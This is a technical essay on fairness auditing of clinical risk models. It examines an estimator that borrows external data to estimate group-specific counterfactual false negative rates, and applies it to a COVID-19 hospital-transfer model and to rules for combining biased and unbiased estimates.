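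With only 100 internal patients, the smallest sample in this set, the internal network should have been much less accurate than the external one, so a well-tuned α should have been close to 1. If it was, the result confirms that even heavy borrowing of h achieves little, but if α was low, these simulations hardly tested borrowing.

### Simulations with diverging data

In the second set of simulations, Wastvedt and colleagues made the external data diverge from the internal data. They fixed the internal sample at 1,000 and multiplied the coefficients linking covariates to group membership in the external data by a factor between −1 and 1. At a factor of 1, the two datasets agree. At 0.5, the covariates are half as informative about membership in the external data, and at 0 they are uninformative. At −1, the relation is reversed, so a characteristic that makes membership more likely in the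 internal data makes it less likely in the external data.

Wastvedt and colleagues ran each setting 500 times. As the factor moved away from 1, α fell towards zero. For the smallest group, the borrowing estimator was never more biased than the internal-only version. They describe its variance as "reasonable".

An example shows how the falling weight limits the damage from diverging external data. Suppose half of all patients have a chronic condition and a 40% risk of the outcome without treatment, while the rest have a 10% risk. In the internal data, the group makes up 8% of patients with the condition and 2% of those without it. The external percentages have the same midpoint on the log-odds scale, but the gap between them is multiplied by the factor. A factor of 0.5 gives 5.7% and 2.8%, and a factor of 0 gives 4.0% for both.

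The following table applies the two formulas above to these figures for 1,000 internal and 10,000 external records, assuming that the auditor tunes α on separate patients. The percentages show how much the estimated cFNR exceeds the true one. They illustrate the mechanism and are not results from the published simulations.

| Factor | d | Bias with α fixed at 0.5 | Typical adaptive α | Bias at that α |
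|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.13 | +7% | 0.50 | +7% |
| 0.5 | −0.24 | +14% | 0.23 | +6% |
| 0 | −0.41 | +25% | 0.09 | +4% |
| −1 | −0.53 | +36% | 0.03 | +1% |

With a fixed weight, the bias keeps growing as the external data diverge further, but with an adaptive weight it is largest at a mild divergence and then shrinks, as is typical of adaptive methods. At a factor of −1, the auditor has nearly stopped borrowing, so the estimate is almost unbiased but no better for having the external data.

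The adaptive figures are for a typical weight, and a single audit could produce a very different one. At a factor of 0.5, the standard error of the weight α is about 0.4 when the auditor has 1,000 patients to tune it on. The weight could easily be 0 or 0.6 instead of 0.23, and at 0.6 the estimated cFNR would be 17% too high.

The calculation suggests that mild divergence should add some bias, but Wastvedt and colleagues found no more bias than in the internal-only estimates. Those estimates may themselves have been biased. They fitted both networks with the same penalty, which pulls predictions closer together and has a stronger effect on a model fitted to 1,000 records than on one fitted to 10,000. An external model could then correct part of the internal model's error, even if it came from a slightly different population. So a bias "less than or equal to" the internal-only level is reassuring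 about borrowing, but the estimate may still be biased.

These simulations also covered only one form of divergence. They scaled all the coefficients by a single factor, so the external data became less informative about every group at once. In practice, the external data may diverge in ways that this scaling doesn't reproduce. The external hospital may serve more members of one group, or its staff may record race by looking at patients while the other hospital asks them. A covariate may also predict membership equally well for three groups and badly for the fourth.

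The range of factors also stops at 1, which leaves out external data in which covariates predict membership more strongly than in the internal data. In the example above, a factor of 1.5 would give a d of +0.35, and a fixed weight of 0.5 would make the cFNR about 15% too low. All the factors in the table push the estimate up, which could cause a false alarm, whereas a factor above 1 could hide a real disparity.

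### Simulations with a membership model that is hard to fit

Borrowing should help most when the internal data are too thin to support a good membership model. Wastvedt and colleagues designed the third set of simulations around this case. They used 500 internal patients and began with 10 covariates that influenced group membership, treatment and the outcome, then added irrelevant ones until there were 40 in total. In some versions, four of the covariates interacted, so that the effect of one depended on the values of others.

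Borrowing did not noticeably change the bias, except for a slight reduction with 40 covariates and no interactions. Wastvedt and colleagues introduce these scenarios as ones in which borrowing reduces both bias and variance, but this slight reduction is the only gain they describe.

One small improvement is weak evidence that obtaining external records is worth an auditor's effort. The improvement also disappeared when interactions made the internal model even harder to fit. This is odd because the external network had 20 times as many records from which to learn those interactions, so borrowing should have helped more.

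### How the Brier score can miss errors in a small group

The Brier score averages over all patients, so a small group has little weight in it. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, a 2023 guide to performance measures, warns that predictions for rare events have little effect on the score. In an extreme example from *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (2021), one image in 100 shows a disease, and a model that gives every image a probability of zero gets a Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent.

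The same thing can happen with group membership. Suppose four groups make up 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% of patients, and the covariates do not help predict which group a patient belongs to. The true probabilities then have an expected Brier score of 0.4648. Now suppose an external model halves the smallest group's probability to 2% and adds the difference to the largest group's. Hoessly shows that an error of e in a probability adds e² to the expected score, so these two errors of 0.02 add 0.0008 and raise it to 0.4656. That is an increase of less than 0.2%, but an auditor who used this model at full weight would double the smallest group's estimated cFNR.

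In a very large sample, even a difference of 0.0008 would identify the better model. With 1,000 patients, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0007, so the model that halves the group would score better than the true probabilities in about one sample in eight.

A larger sample would not solve the problem of using one α for all groups. Suppose the external model is better than the internal one for the large groups but halves the estimated size of the smallest. The internal model's mean squared error, summed over groups, is 0.0040, and the external model's is 0.0010, of which 0.0008 comes from the halving. The formula for the typical weight then gives 0.80, which is right for predicting membership overall but raises the smallest group's estimated cFNR from 0.375 to 0.63. The second set of simulations could not test for this failure separately because its factor changed the data for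 all groups together.

Some researchers have tried to fix the Brier score for rare classes. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, a 2026 paper on evaluation measures, reports Wallace and Dahabreh's finding that models tend to underestimate the probability of a minority class even when overall calibration looks good. In a membership model, this error would make d negative and the cFNR too high. Wallace and Dahabreh proposed a stratified Brier score, which is averaged separately over members of the class and non-members. The chest x-ray paper suggests adding the two averages so that members and non-members count equally, however rare the class is.

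The repair would make this estimator worse. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016), a paper on prediction with unbalanced classes, points out that the minority's part of the stratified score would be zero if every predicted probability were 1. Overestimates therefore improve that part. Even with the majority's part added, the score for a group that makes up 4% of patients, with no useful covariates, is lowest when the model gives everyone a 50% chance of belonging to the group. An auditor who tuned α this way would favour external data that overstate the group's size, and the cFNR would come out too low.

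A more direct check is to compare predicted and actual membership for the small group alone. Hoessly describes a general version, called calibration in the large, which subtracts the average outcome from the average prediction. For this estimator, the comparison should use the same risk weights as the denominator:

1 + d ≈ Σ μ₀*(X) h_E(X, a) over all patients ÷ Σ μ₀*(X) over members of the group

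The check needs no new data, because the auditor already knows which group each internal patient belongs to. It works for each group separately and measures the error that enters the cFNR. In the example with the chronic condition, 1,000 internal patients would include about 50 group members, and chance alone would move the ratio by about 15%. In most samples, the check would therefore detect an external model that halves the group's share, but it would not reliably detect one that is wrong by a tenth.

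### Tuning the weight on the patients used to fit the model

The internal membership model may also have an unfair advantage when the auditor chooses α. Wastvedt and colleagues fit h_I to the internal patients, then look for the blend that best predicts those same patients' groups. They describe cross-fitting, in which each patient's prediction comes from a model trained on other patients, only for the propensity score and outcome models. If they did not also use it when tuning α, they scored the internal model on its own training data.

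Suppose an audit has no covariates and the group's true share is 4%, but by chance the internal sample of 1,000 patients contains 50 members. The internal model gives everyone a 5% probability, while the external model gives the correct 4%. On these 1,000 patients, 5% has the lowest Brier score of any single probability. The blend that scores best on them therefore has an α of zero, even though the external model is better.

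The same result holds for any internal model that fits its own sample better than every blend does. Flexible models are the most likely to do so. With 40 covariates and four groups, a network of the size used in the simulations has about 4,500 parameters, or nine for each of the 500 internal patients. The penalty keeps the network from fitting the sample perfectly, so α need not be exactly zero, but the comparison still favours the internal model.

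Tuning on the same patients therefore leads to too little borrowing, which limits the harm from divergent external data but also wastes good external data. This could explain why borrowing added almost no bias and brought almost no gain in the published simulations. It also makes a low α hard to interpret, because the two populations may differ, or the internal model may have scored better because the auditor tested it on its own training data.

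An auditor can distinguish between these explanations by cross-fitting h_I as well and choosing α from the resulting predictions. If α is much higher than before, overfitting had probably lowered it.

However, a higher α would not necessarily give a more accurate cFNR, because it reduces the cancellation that an internal h provides when the sample happens to contain too many or too few group members. The weight that best predicts group membership in new patients can therefore differ from the one that minimizes the error in the cFNR.

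## The audit of a COVID-19 hospital transfer model

Wastvedt and colleagues tried their estimator on a risk model that a large Midwestern health system used during the COVID-19 pandemic. The health system had set aside a hospital for COVID-19 patients, called a cohort hospital, and staff used the model's scores to help decide whom to transfer there. The health system trained the model on data from 1,469 adults to predict severe disease, defined as intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death.

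The audit doesn't name the health system, but *A 12-hospital prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support prognostic algorithm* (Lupei, Li and colleagues, 2022) almost certainly describes the same model. Lupei and colleagues trained their model on the same number of adults to predict the same three events, and most of them worked at the University of Minnesota, as did the auditors. When the model ran live in emergency departments, it missed 84 of 250 severe cases at a cut-off of 0.15, an ordinary FNR of 0.34.

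Lupei and colleagues also checked the model for fairness by comparing its AUC across racial groups. They found no significant differences and concluded that the model performed equitably. The evidence for this is weak, partly because the groups were small (the interval for Black patients ran from 0.82 to 1.0). It is also weak because the AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so a model can rank a group's patients well and still mark most of that group's cases as low risk.

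A patient the model missed may have lost a survival benefit. Bergman, Usher and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Outcomes and Process of Care for Patients Treated at Hospitals*, studied 5,504 COVID-19 admissions in what is probably the same health system. After adjustment for how ill patients were, the odds of dying in hospital were about 25% lower at the dedicated COVID-19 hospitals (95% interval 5% to 41%). The study was observational, so unrecorded differences between patients could explain part of the gap.

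### The patients in each dataset

The internal data covered 3,649 adults who tested positive between October 2020 and January 2022. Wastvedt and colleagues marked patients who scored above 0.15, roughly the top fifth, as high risk. The treatment was transfer to the cohort hospital, and the outcome was death or hospital readmission within 30 days. The cFNR is therefore the share marked low risk among patients who would have died or been readmitted without a transfer. The model was trained to predict a different outcome, so a high cFNR could mean that it predicts severe disease well but readmission badly.

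The covariates were existing illnesses, home medications, earlier emergency visits, laboratory results and vital signs. Wastvedt and colleagues dropped any covariate that was missing for more than two thirds of patients and used a random forest to predict the remaining missing values. They then used the lasso, a regression method that discards weak predictors, to choose covariates separately for each component of the estimator. The treatment and outcome models were logistic regressions, and the internal group-membership model was a neural network with 50 hidden units.

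The external data came from 8,449 patients in the same health system who did not have a matching positive test and risk score. The data included the same broad types of covariates, though not all the same ones. The external membership model was a neural network with 100 hidden units.

Patients reported their own race and ethnicity, and Wastvedt and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups. They put everyone who reported Hispanic or Latino ethnicity in one group, regardless of race. They removed patients who marked "other" or more than one race, because those records did not contain enough information to place them. The table gives the published shares and approximate head counts calculated from them.

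| Group | Internal share | Internal patients | External share | External patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 74.1% | 2,704 | 59.2% | 5,002 |
| Black or African American | 13.9% | 507 | 20% | 1,690 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6.3% | 230 | 8.6% | 727 |
| Asian | 4.2% | 153 | 11.2% | 946 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.5% | 55 | 1% | 84 |

The external dataset is more than twice as large as the internal one, but it adds only about 84 American Indian or Alaska Native patients to the 55 already in the audit. A group that is rare in the audit sample is often rare in the surrounding population too, so even a large external dataset may contain few of its members. If the group makes up 1% of the population, an auditor would need about 100,000 external records to find 1,000 members.

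The possible gain in precision is correspondingly small. If the two datasets matched perfectly, pooling them would reduce the chance error in the American Indian or Alaska Native share from about 13% of its value to about 8%. For Asian patients, the external data add about 946 people to 153, which would reduce the error from about 8% to 3% by the same calculation. Asian patients had the most external data, but their share also differs most between the datasets, which made the external data least trustworthy for them.

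### A borrowing weight of 0.004

Wastvedt and colleagues chose α by the Brier score, as in their simulations, and got 0.004, so the audit borrowed almost nothing from the external model. If the external model gave a patient a 20% chance of being Black and the internal model gave 14%, the blended probability would be 14.02%.

The fixed-weight formula, which divides the estimate by 1 + α × d, shows how far the external data could have moved the results. The audit does not report each group's share of cases, so the next table uses each group's share of patients as a rough substitute when calculating d. For Asian patients, the two shares are 11.2% and 4.2%. The first is 2.67 times the second, so d is 2.67 − 1 = +1.67.

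| Group | d | Change at α = 0.004 | Change at α = 0.5 | Change at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.20 | +0.1% | +11% | +25% |
| Black or African American | +0.44 | −0.2% | −18% | −30% |
| Hispanic or Latino | +0.37 | −0.1% | −15% | −27% |
| Asian | +1.67 | −0.7% | −45% | −63% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | −0.33 | +0.1% | +20% | +50% |

At the chosen weight, the largest change is 0.7%, which would lower a cFNR of 0.40 to 0.397. The true values of d may differ from these, but even an external model that put a group's share of cases at ten times the internal figure would lower the estimate by only 3.5%. At a weight of 0.5, the estimated cFNR for Asian patients might have fallen by almost half, and an auditor could have overlooked a serious disparity.

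The difference in group shares is large enough to explain the low weight on its own. Suppose each of the two membership models had used no covariates and assigned every patient the group shares in its own dataset. The squared differences between the external and internal shares add up to 0.031. With 3,649 patients, the squared chance errors in the internal shares add up to about 0.00012. If the auditor tuned α on separate patients, its typical value would be 0.00012 ÷ (0.00012 + 0.031), or about 0.004.

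The close match with the published figure is partly luck. The real models used covariates, which would make the internal model's errors larger and push α up, while tuning α on the same patients used to fit the internal model would push it down. An α calculated from 3,649 patients would also vary by roughly 0.05 from one sample to the next. We can infer from the weight that the external model did much worse than the internal one on these patients, but not how much of the gap came from a real difference between the populations.

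It is even less informative about the smallest group. About 70% of the 0.031 comes from the white share and less than 0.1% from the American Indian or Alaska Native share. Even if the external data had been perfect for that group, α would have been almost the same.

### Results by group

Wastvedt and colleagues compared three estimates for each group: the weighted estimate from their earlier paper, the new estimate from internal data only, and the new estimate with borrowing. They calculated the intervals by repeating each estimate on 200 random resamples of the patients and cutting off anything below 0 or above 1.

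The clearest improvement was for Black patients. Both versions of the new estimator gave them a much narrower interval than the weighted estimator did, although the group had only 11 false negatives. This gain came from the reformulation rather than the external data, since the internal-only version improved as well. If the cut-off divided Black patients in the same proportions as the whole sample, about 400 of them contributed to the estimate of the group's share of misses, instead of 11. White patients already had plenty of cases, and their interval narrowed only slightly.

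For American Indian or Alaska Native patients, the weighted estimate was 1, which would mean that the model missed every case in the group. The weighted estimator returns exactly 1 when no untreated group member who had the outcome was marked high risk, and with 55 patients there may have been only one or two untreated members who had the outcome. Resampling them gives 1 every time, so the method could not produce an interval. The new estimator gave a more plausible value, but its interval ran from 0 to 1, which covers every possible rate, so the audit gave no information about how well the model serves this group.

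Lupei and colleagues used race as a predictor in the model but had no American Indian or Alaska Native category. Their "other" category contained 22 of the 1,469 training patients, who had about four times the odds of severe disease that white patients had, other things being equal. If the health system recorded American Indian patients as "other", a patient who would score 5% if recorded as white would instead score about 18%, enough to cross the cut-off. We would then expect the model to miss fewer of the group's cases, which makes the weighted estimate of 1 seem even more likely to be a result of chance in a small sample.

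The results for Asian and Hispanic patients are harder to interpret, because the new estimates differ substantially from the weighted ones. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest that the weighted method's intervals may contain the true rate less often than they should in these groups, each of which had fewer than 10 false negatives. The weighted interval for Asian patients looks narrower than the new one only because the part below 0 was cut off.

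Another possible explanation is that the independence assumption fails for these groups, which would tend to pull their new estimates towards the overall rate. Lupei and colleagues offer some evidence on this, but for severe disease rather than readmission or death. After adjustment for age, illnesses, medications and vital signs, Asian patients had 1.59 times the odds of severe disease that white patients had (95% interval 0.77 to 3.26), and Hispanic patients had 1.49 times the odds (0.67 to 3.30). Both intervals are compatible with equal risks and with large differences.

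A higher risk in one group would not necessarily bias its cFNR. If every Asian patient had 1.5 times the risk of a similar white patient, the group's misses and cases would both rise by half, leaving its true cFNR unchanged. The extra risk would cause bias if it were concentrated in patients the model marked as low risk. With so few false negatives, the audit cannot show whether the new method corrected a noisy estimate for these two groups or hid a real disparity.

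### Why the two datasets may have disagreed

Wastvedt and colleagues don't explain the low weight, so the explanation here is an inference. Both datasets came from one health system, but they covered different kinds of patients. The internal patients all had COVID-19, while the external patients generally did not have a matching positive test. The pandemic did not affect every community equally or at the same time, so a COVID-19 diagnosis was related to group membership.

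The records of Lupei and colleagues show how quickly the mix of patients could change. Among patients who tested positive between March and August 2020, excluding those recorded as "other" or "declined", about 43% were white and 10% were Asian. Between late August and early October 2020, the figures were 59% and 6%. In the audit's internal data, which begin later that October, they were 74% and 4%. Bergman and colleagues, whose data begin in March 2020, found that 11.2% of admitted COVID-19 patients were Asian. These studies selected patients in different ways, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, an auditor who borrowed data on the same hospitals' COVID-19 patients from a few months earlier could have had much the same problem.

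The covariates probably also differed in meaning. Low blood oxygen often reflects the infection in a COVID-19 patient, but in another patient it more likely reflects a chronic lung or heart condition. The two kinds of patient may come from different groups, so the same reading could predict group membership differently in the two datasets. The external records also lacked some of the internal covariates, so the external model could not have reproduced the internal one exactly even if the populations had been identical.

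Timing may have affected the internal data too. Bergman and colleagues report that the dedicated hospitals served the system through June 2021, but the audit includes patients until January 2022. If this was the same system, nobody in the last six months could have been transferred, and those patients supplied many of the untreated outcomes. Ignorability then requires the covariates to capture everything that changed between the two periods and affected patients' outcomes. Wastvedt and colleagues do not list the date of the positive test among their covariates. Outcomes changed earlier in the pandemic, when the rate of severe disease among patients who tested positive in the study by Lupei and colleagues fell from 26% to 18% between that study's first two periods.

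### What the racial categories measure

The health system's records contained 8 different answers to the race question and 48 to the ethnicity question, and the audit reduced them to five groups. Wastvedt and colleagues caution that racial categories remain "socially constructed labels" however finely an auditor divides them. They want such audits to examine the training data, the choice of patients to score and how staff act on the scores, as well as error rates.

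Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes proposed replacing racial labels in fairness work with groups that an algorithm infers from patterns of segregation. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) called it "a grave error" to supplant existing categories in this way. They suggested describing a model's performance by several measures of race, such as how people identify themselves and how others identify them. An auditor borrowing external data for such an analysis would need a separate membership model for each measure, fitted to external records that use that measure, because a model that predicts how patients describe themselves may be wrong about how hospital staff see them.

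## How total error changes as external data become more biased

Wastvedt and colleagues set their weight by how well it predicted group membership, which is only loosely related to the error in the cFNR. If the external records include outcomes and predictions, the auditor has two estimates of the false negative rate and can try to minimise total error directly. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, analysed this problem in a general form that they first presented in 2022. They combine an unbiased but noisy estimate with a more precise one that may be biased, and plot the MSE of the combination against the bias. In their examples, the noisy estimate comes from a small randomised trial and the precise one from a large observational study, but the same mathematics applies to an audit sample and an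 external dataset.

### The best borrowing weight

Write λ (lambda) for the borrowing weight and b for the bias of the external estimate, and let σ_I² and σ_E² be the internal and external variances. If the two datasets have no patients in common, the estimates are independent and

MSE = λ² (b² + σ_E²) + (1 − λ)² σ_I²

The first term is the error that the external estimate brings in, and the second is what remains of the internal noise. The derivative with respect to λ is 2λ(b² + σ_E²) − 2(1 − λ)σ_I². Setting it to zero gives the best weight:

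λ = σ_I² ÷ (b² + σ_I² + σ_E²)

In the running example, the model missed 6 of 12 internal cases and 60 of 300 external ones, so the variances of the internal and external estimates are about 0.0208 and 0.0005. The best weight on the external estimate is 0.98 if that estimate has no bias, 0.66 if its bias is 0.1 and 0.19 if its bias is 0.3.

At the best weight, the relative MSE is 1 − λ. An auditor who knew the bias could therefore always borrow without raising the MSE, although with a bias of 0.3 it would fall by only 19%. The weight doesn't need to be exact, because any weight above zero and below twice the best one lowers the MSE. With a bias of 0.3, any positive weight below 0.37 would help.

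### Estimating the weight from the data

Since the bias is unknown, Oberst and colleagues propose replacing it with a plug-in estimate, the observed gap between the two estimates. In the running example, the gap is 0.30, so the plug-in weight is 0.19 and the combined FNR is 0.44.

An auditor who ignores possible bias would weight each estimate by its precision alone. The external estimate then gets a weight of 0.98, and the combined FNR is 0.21. If the true bias is 0.3, the combined estimate has about four times the MSE of the internal estimate. Weighting by precision lowers the MSE only when the bias is smaller than the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, which is √(0.0208 + 0.0005), or 0.146.

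The plug-in rule is much more conservative. As the gap grows, the rule moves the internal estimate by more at first and then by less, because the weight eventually falls faster than the gap grows. In the running example, the largest possible move is 0.07, at a gap of 0.146, so the combined FNR always lies between 0.43 and 0.57.

There is a limit to how far the external estimate can move the plug-in estimate, so the damage from its bias is limited too. Oberst and colleagues proved that the plug-in estimate's relative MSE is at most 2.25, however biased the external estimate is, provided that the internal estimate is unbiased, the two estimates are independent and their variances are known. Their proof uses an adversary who sees both estimates and moves the external one to where it does the most harm. That point's distance from the internal estimate is one standard error of the gap between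 the two estimates. Real external data are not chosen this way, so the actual worst case is milder.

With 12 cases, the doubtful condition is that the variances are known. The usual formula for the internal variance, p(1 − p) ÷ 12, depends on the estimated rate p. If the model had missed none of the 12, the formula would give a variance of zero and a plug-in weight of zero, so the auditor would report an FNR of 0 without borrowing any external data. Oberst and colleagues give a more general bound for estimated variances, but it depends on how those estimates behave.

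### The curve of relative MSE against bias

Oberst and colleagues plotted the plug-in rule's relative MSE against the bias. The curve started below 1, rose above 1 to a peak, then fell back towards 1. A small bias adds less error than borrowing removes by reducing noise. A very large bias is obvious from the data, so the rule gives the external estimate almost no weight. Borrowing increases error at intermediate biases, which are large enough to matter but too small to detect reliably.

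The simulation used two independent, normally distributed estimates, each an average of 1,000 observations with a variance of 1, and was repeated 10,000 times. The plug-in rule stopped being worthwhile at a bias of about 0.06, or 2/√n, where n is the number of observations. Nearly all the rules compared performed worst at a bias between 0.10 and 0.15, or 3/√n to 5/√n.

In this setting, the internal and external estimates both have a standard error of 1/√n. An auditor whose external data are far more precise therefore cannot use the figure of 2 directly. For normal estimates with known variances, the calculated threshold is about 1.45 times the standard error of the gap between the two estimates, or about 2/√n when they are equally precise. In the running example, the threshold is 0.21, whereas two internal standard errors would be 0.29.

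Oberst and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation modelled on SPRINT, a trial of blood pressure targets with 9,361 patients. They added a simulated observational study in which patients with kidney disease, which the records didn't show, were more likely to get intensive treatment. With 100,000 observational patients, the plug-in rule beat the trial alone as long as kidney disease multiplied the odds of intensive treatment by less than about 2.7. This threshold fell slightly as the observational study grew. Oberst and colleagues recommend running a simulation like this before borrowing, with figures that resemble the auditor's own data.

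More internal data also lower the threshold, because a smaller bias is then enough to outweigh the remaining noise. Four times as many internal cases would halve or nearly halve it. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) reports this pattern for simple pooling. In estimating how a treatment effect varies between patients, pooling began to do worse than the paper's own method at a bias of 0.5 to 0.75 standard deviations with 300 trial patients, and at 0.25 to 0.5 with 3,000. External data that help with a group of 12 may therefore be too biased to use for a group of 120.

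Newer rules have a similar curve. *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (2025) chooses its weight by cross-validation, which tests candidate weights on data held out from fitting. At a bias of about 0.8 standard errors, the method's MSE was 10% to 35% lower than the MSE from the experiment alone. The two were about the same at 1.2 standard errors, and at 2 the method's MSE was 1.2 to 1.8 times the experiment's.

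### Why no rule wins at every bias

If a rule for combining the internal and external estimates has a lower MSE than the internal estimate at some biases, it must have a higher MSE at others. To see why, suppose the auditor replaces the external estimate with an arbitrary number, such as 0.20. This number has no sampling error, and its bias is its distance from the true FNR. A rule that reduced the MSE at every bias would reduce it here too, so the auditor would have improved on the internal estimate without any information. Oberst and colleagues use a similar argument to explain Charles Stein's 1956 result that no estimator of a single normal mean has a lower MSE than the sample average at every true value.

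In practice, the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the FNR. The only evidence about it is the gap between the internal and external estimates, and the variance of that gap is the sum of their variances. In the running example, the standard error is 0.144 for the internal FNR and 0.146 for the bias. Even unlimited external data would only reduce the standard error of the bias to 0.144. If the true bias were 0.2, a test at the 5% level would detect it in only about 28% of samples.

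The impossibility applies to a single error rate. With three or more error rates, a rule can guarantee a lower total squared error. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix, 2023) describes a simple version from 1991 for K estimates with equal variances. It gives every external estimate the same weight, (K − 2)σ_I² divided by the sum of the squared gaps, capped at 1.

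The guarantee may not help much in a fairness audit, because the total error can fall while one group's error rises. Take five groups with 12 cases each and an internal variance of 0.0208. Four of them have a gap of 0.1, and the fifth, our small group, has a gap of 0.3. The squared gaps add up to 0.13, so the external data get a weight of 0.48 in every group. The small group's estimate drops from 0.50 to 0.36, whereas the plug-in rule would have moved it only to 0.44. The small gaps in the other four groups have increased the weight on external data that may be wrong for the fifth.

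### Comparing the rules

For a single error rate, the shrinkage rule that Oberst and colleagues tested is similar to the plug-in rule, but it divides the internal variance by the squared gap alone. It does this because the squared gap already includes both variances on average, so the plug-in rule counts them twice. In the running example, the shrinkage weight is 0.23, slightly above the plug-in weight of 0.19. Unless it is capped at 1, the shrinkage weight becomes very large when the gap is near zero, and in the simulation the uncapped rule did not beat the internal estimate at any level of bias.

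Test-then-pool first tests whether the gap between the internal and external estimates is significant. If it is, the auditor uses the internal estimate alone. Otherwise, the auditor averages the two, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The gap in the running example is 2.05 standard errors, just over the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the auditor would report 0.50. If the model had missed 65 of the 300 external cases instead of 60, the gap would not be significant and the auditor would report 0.22. *A Non-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Bounding Bias in Hybrid Control Trials* (2025) repeats a common criticism of this approach, that such tests often miss a real bias.

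Soft thresholding removes the jump. It also combines the estimates by variance when the gap between them is small, but once the gap passes the cut-off, it shifts the internal estimate toward the external one by a fixed amount. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, chose the cut-off so that the rule performs as closely as possible to the one they would use if the maximum possible bias were known. For the running example, their formula gives a cut-off of about 1.34 standard errors and an estimate of 0.31.

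The table shows the relative MSE of four rules in the running example, assuming normally distributed estimates and an internal variance fixed at 0.0208. The second column shows the relative MSE that an auditor who knew the bias could achieve.

| Bias | Best weight | Variance weighting | Plug-in | Test-then-pool | Soft thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
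| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 1.85 | 0.96 | 1.81 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 4.13 | 1.19 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 7.3 | 1.25 | 2.16 | 2.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 16.5 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 2.73 |

The plug-in rule has the lowest worst-case relative MSE, about 1.25, but it also reduces error the least when the external data are good. Even with no bias, it only halves the error, because it treats chance differences between the datasets as bias. Soft thresholding removes 91% of the error when there is no bias, but at large biases its relative MSE settles near 2.7 instead of returning to 1.

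Oberst and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulations across many combinations of sample size, variance and correlation. The plug-in rule tolerated more bias than the alternatives in every combination, and no alternative had both a better best case and a better worst case. But they tested most of the alternatives at only one default setting, and some other settings of soft thresholding tolerated slightly more bias.

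Published advice on soft thresholding conflicts. *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024) advises against it because the fixed pull remains however large the bias is. Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, recommend it and report that it has a lower worst-case risk than the other two rules they compare, test-then-pool and variance weighting. In the running example, test-then-pool has a lower worst-case risk than soft thresholding. With their default cut-off of 1.96, soft thresholding has a relative MSE of 4.7 at large biases, while test-then-pool peaks at 2.4.

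The disagreement stems mostly from differences in how much more precise the external estimate is. Armstrong and colleagues applied their rule to a study of newspapers and voter turnout in which the two estimates had standard errors of 0.14 and 0.09. The worst-case MSE was 25% above that of the unbiased estimate for soft thresholding and 87% above it for test-then-pool. In a study of schooling and wages, the standard errors were 0.0239 and 0.0003, and soft thresholding did worse, with an increase of 427% compared with 147% for test-then-pool. When one estimate is so much more precise, ignoring it could waste a great deal of information, so a rule that tries to avoid this must rely heavily on that estimate. For such cases, Armstrong and colleagues suggest capping the worst-case increase, for example at 50%, and choosing the best rule within that limit.

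The running example is more like the schooling study because its external variance is 39 times smaller than its internal variance. If the auditor has no outside reason to think the bias is below about 0.2, the plug-in rule is the safest of these choices. If the auditor has good reason to believe the bias is below 0.1, such as records from the same hospital a year earlier, soft thresholding would be better.

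### Why adaptive borrowing added no bias in earlier simulations

In the simulations with diverging external data, the borrowing estimator of Wastvedt and colleagues was never more biased than the internal-only version. This may seem inconsistent with the table, where the plug-in estimate is wrong by 0.05 on average at a true bias of 0.3. Most of the plug-in estimate's extra MSE comes from this error.

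An estimate can have almost no bias and still have a higher MSE than the internal estimate. When the external data have a bias of 0.6, the test in test-then-pool fails to detect it in only about one sample in 60, so the average error is less than 0.01. But in those samples the estimate is off by more than 0.5, which raises the MSE by 16%. A graph of bias alone would not show this increase. Wastvedt and colleagues did not compare the MSEs, so we cannot tell whether borrowing raised the total error at some levels of divergence.

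Their setting also differed from the one Oberst and colleagues analysed, because the penalty on the membership model may have biased the internal estimate too. They tuned the weight on 1,000 patients, which provide much more information about divergence than 12 cases do, so the procedure may already have stopped borrowing at many of the divergences they tried. With fewer internal records, it would have kept borrowing at larger divergences. A simulation could show where the harmful range lies for this estimator if it reported relative MSE at several internal sample sizes and closely spaced levels of divergence.

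### Confidence intervals after adaptive borrowing

An auditor who reports a combined FNR also needs an interval around it. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails because the spread of the combined estimate depends on the unknown bias. Armstrong and colleagues show that no amount of such data would be enough to determine that spread, because the uncertainty about the bias stays as large as the noise.

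They also cite a stronger result, that an interval valid at every possible bias must be nearly as long on average as the internal-only interval, even when the bias is close to zero. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) describes a similar limit from earlier work on pooling, that the interval can shrink by at most a constant factor. So adaptive borrowing can improve the estimate when the external data are good, but it cannot also produce a much shorter interval that the auditor can trust regardless of the bias.

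Tests have a similar limit. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) explains that, when a problem has a single most powerful test, borrowing cannot increase the chance of detecting a real effect without raising the maximum rate of false alarms. This holds even if the method discounts external data that conflict with the internal data. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) draws the same conclusion for historical data in clinical trials. An auditor who wants at most 5% false alarms, however biased the external data are, therefore gains no power to detect a disparity from borrowing.

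Studies of particular methods show how far coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, can fall:

- In the newspaper study, Armstrong and colleagues calculated that a nominal 95% interval after test-then-pool could cover as little as 67% of the time. An interval centred on the soft-thresholding estimate, but with the unbiased estimate's standard error, covered between 93% and 98%.
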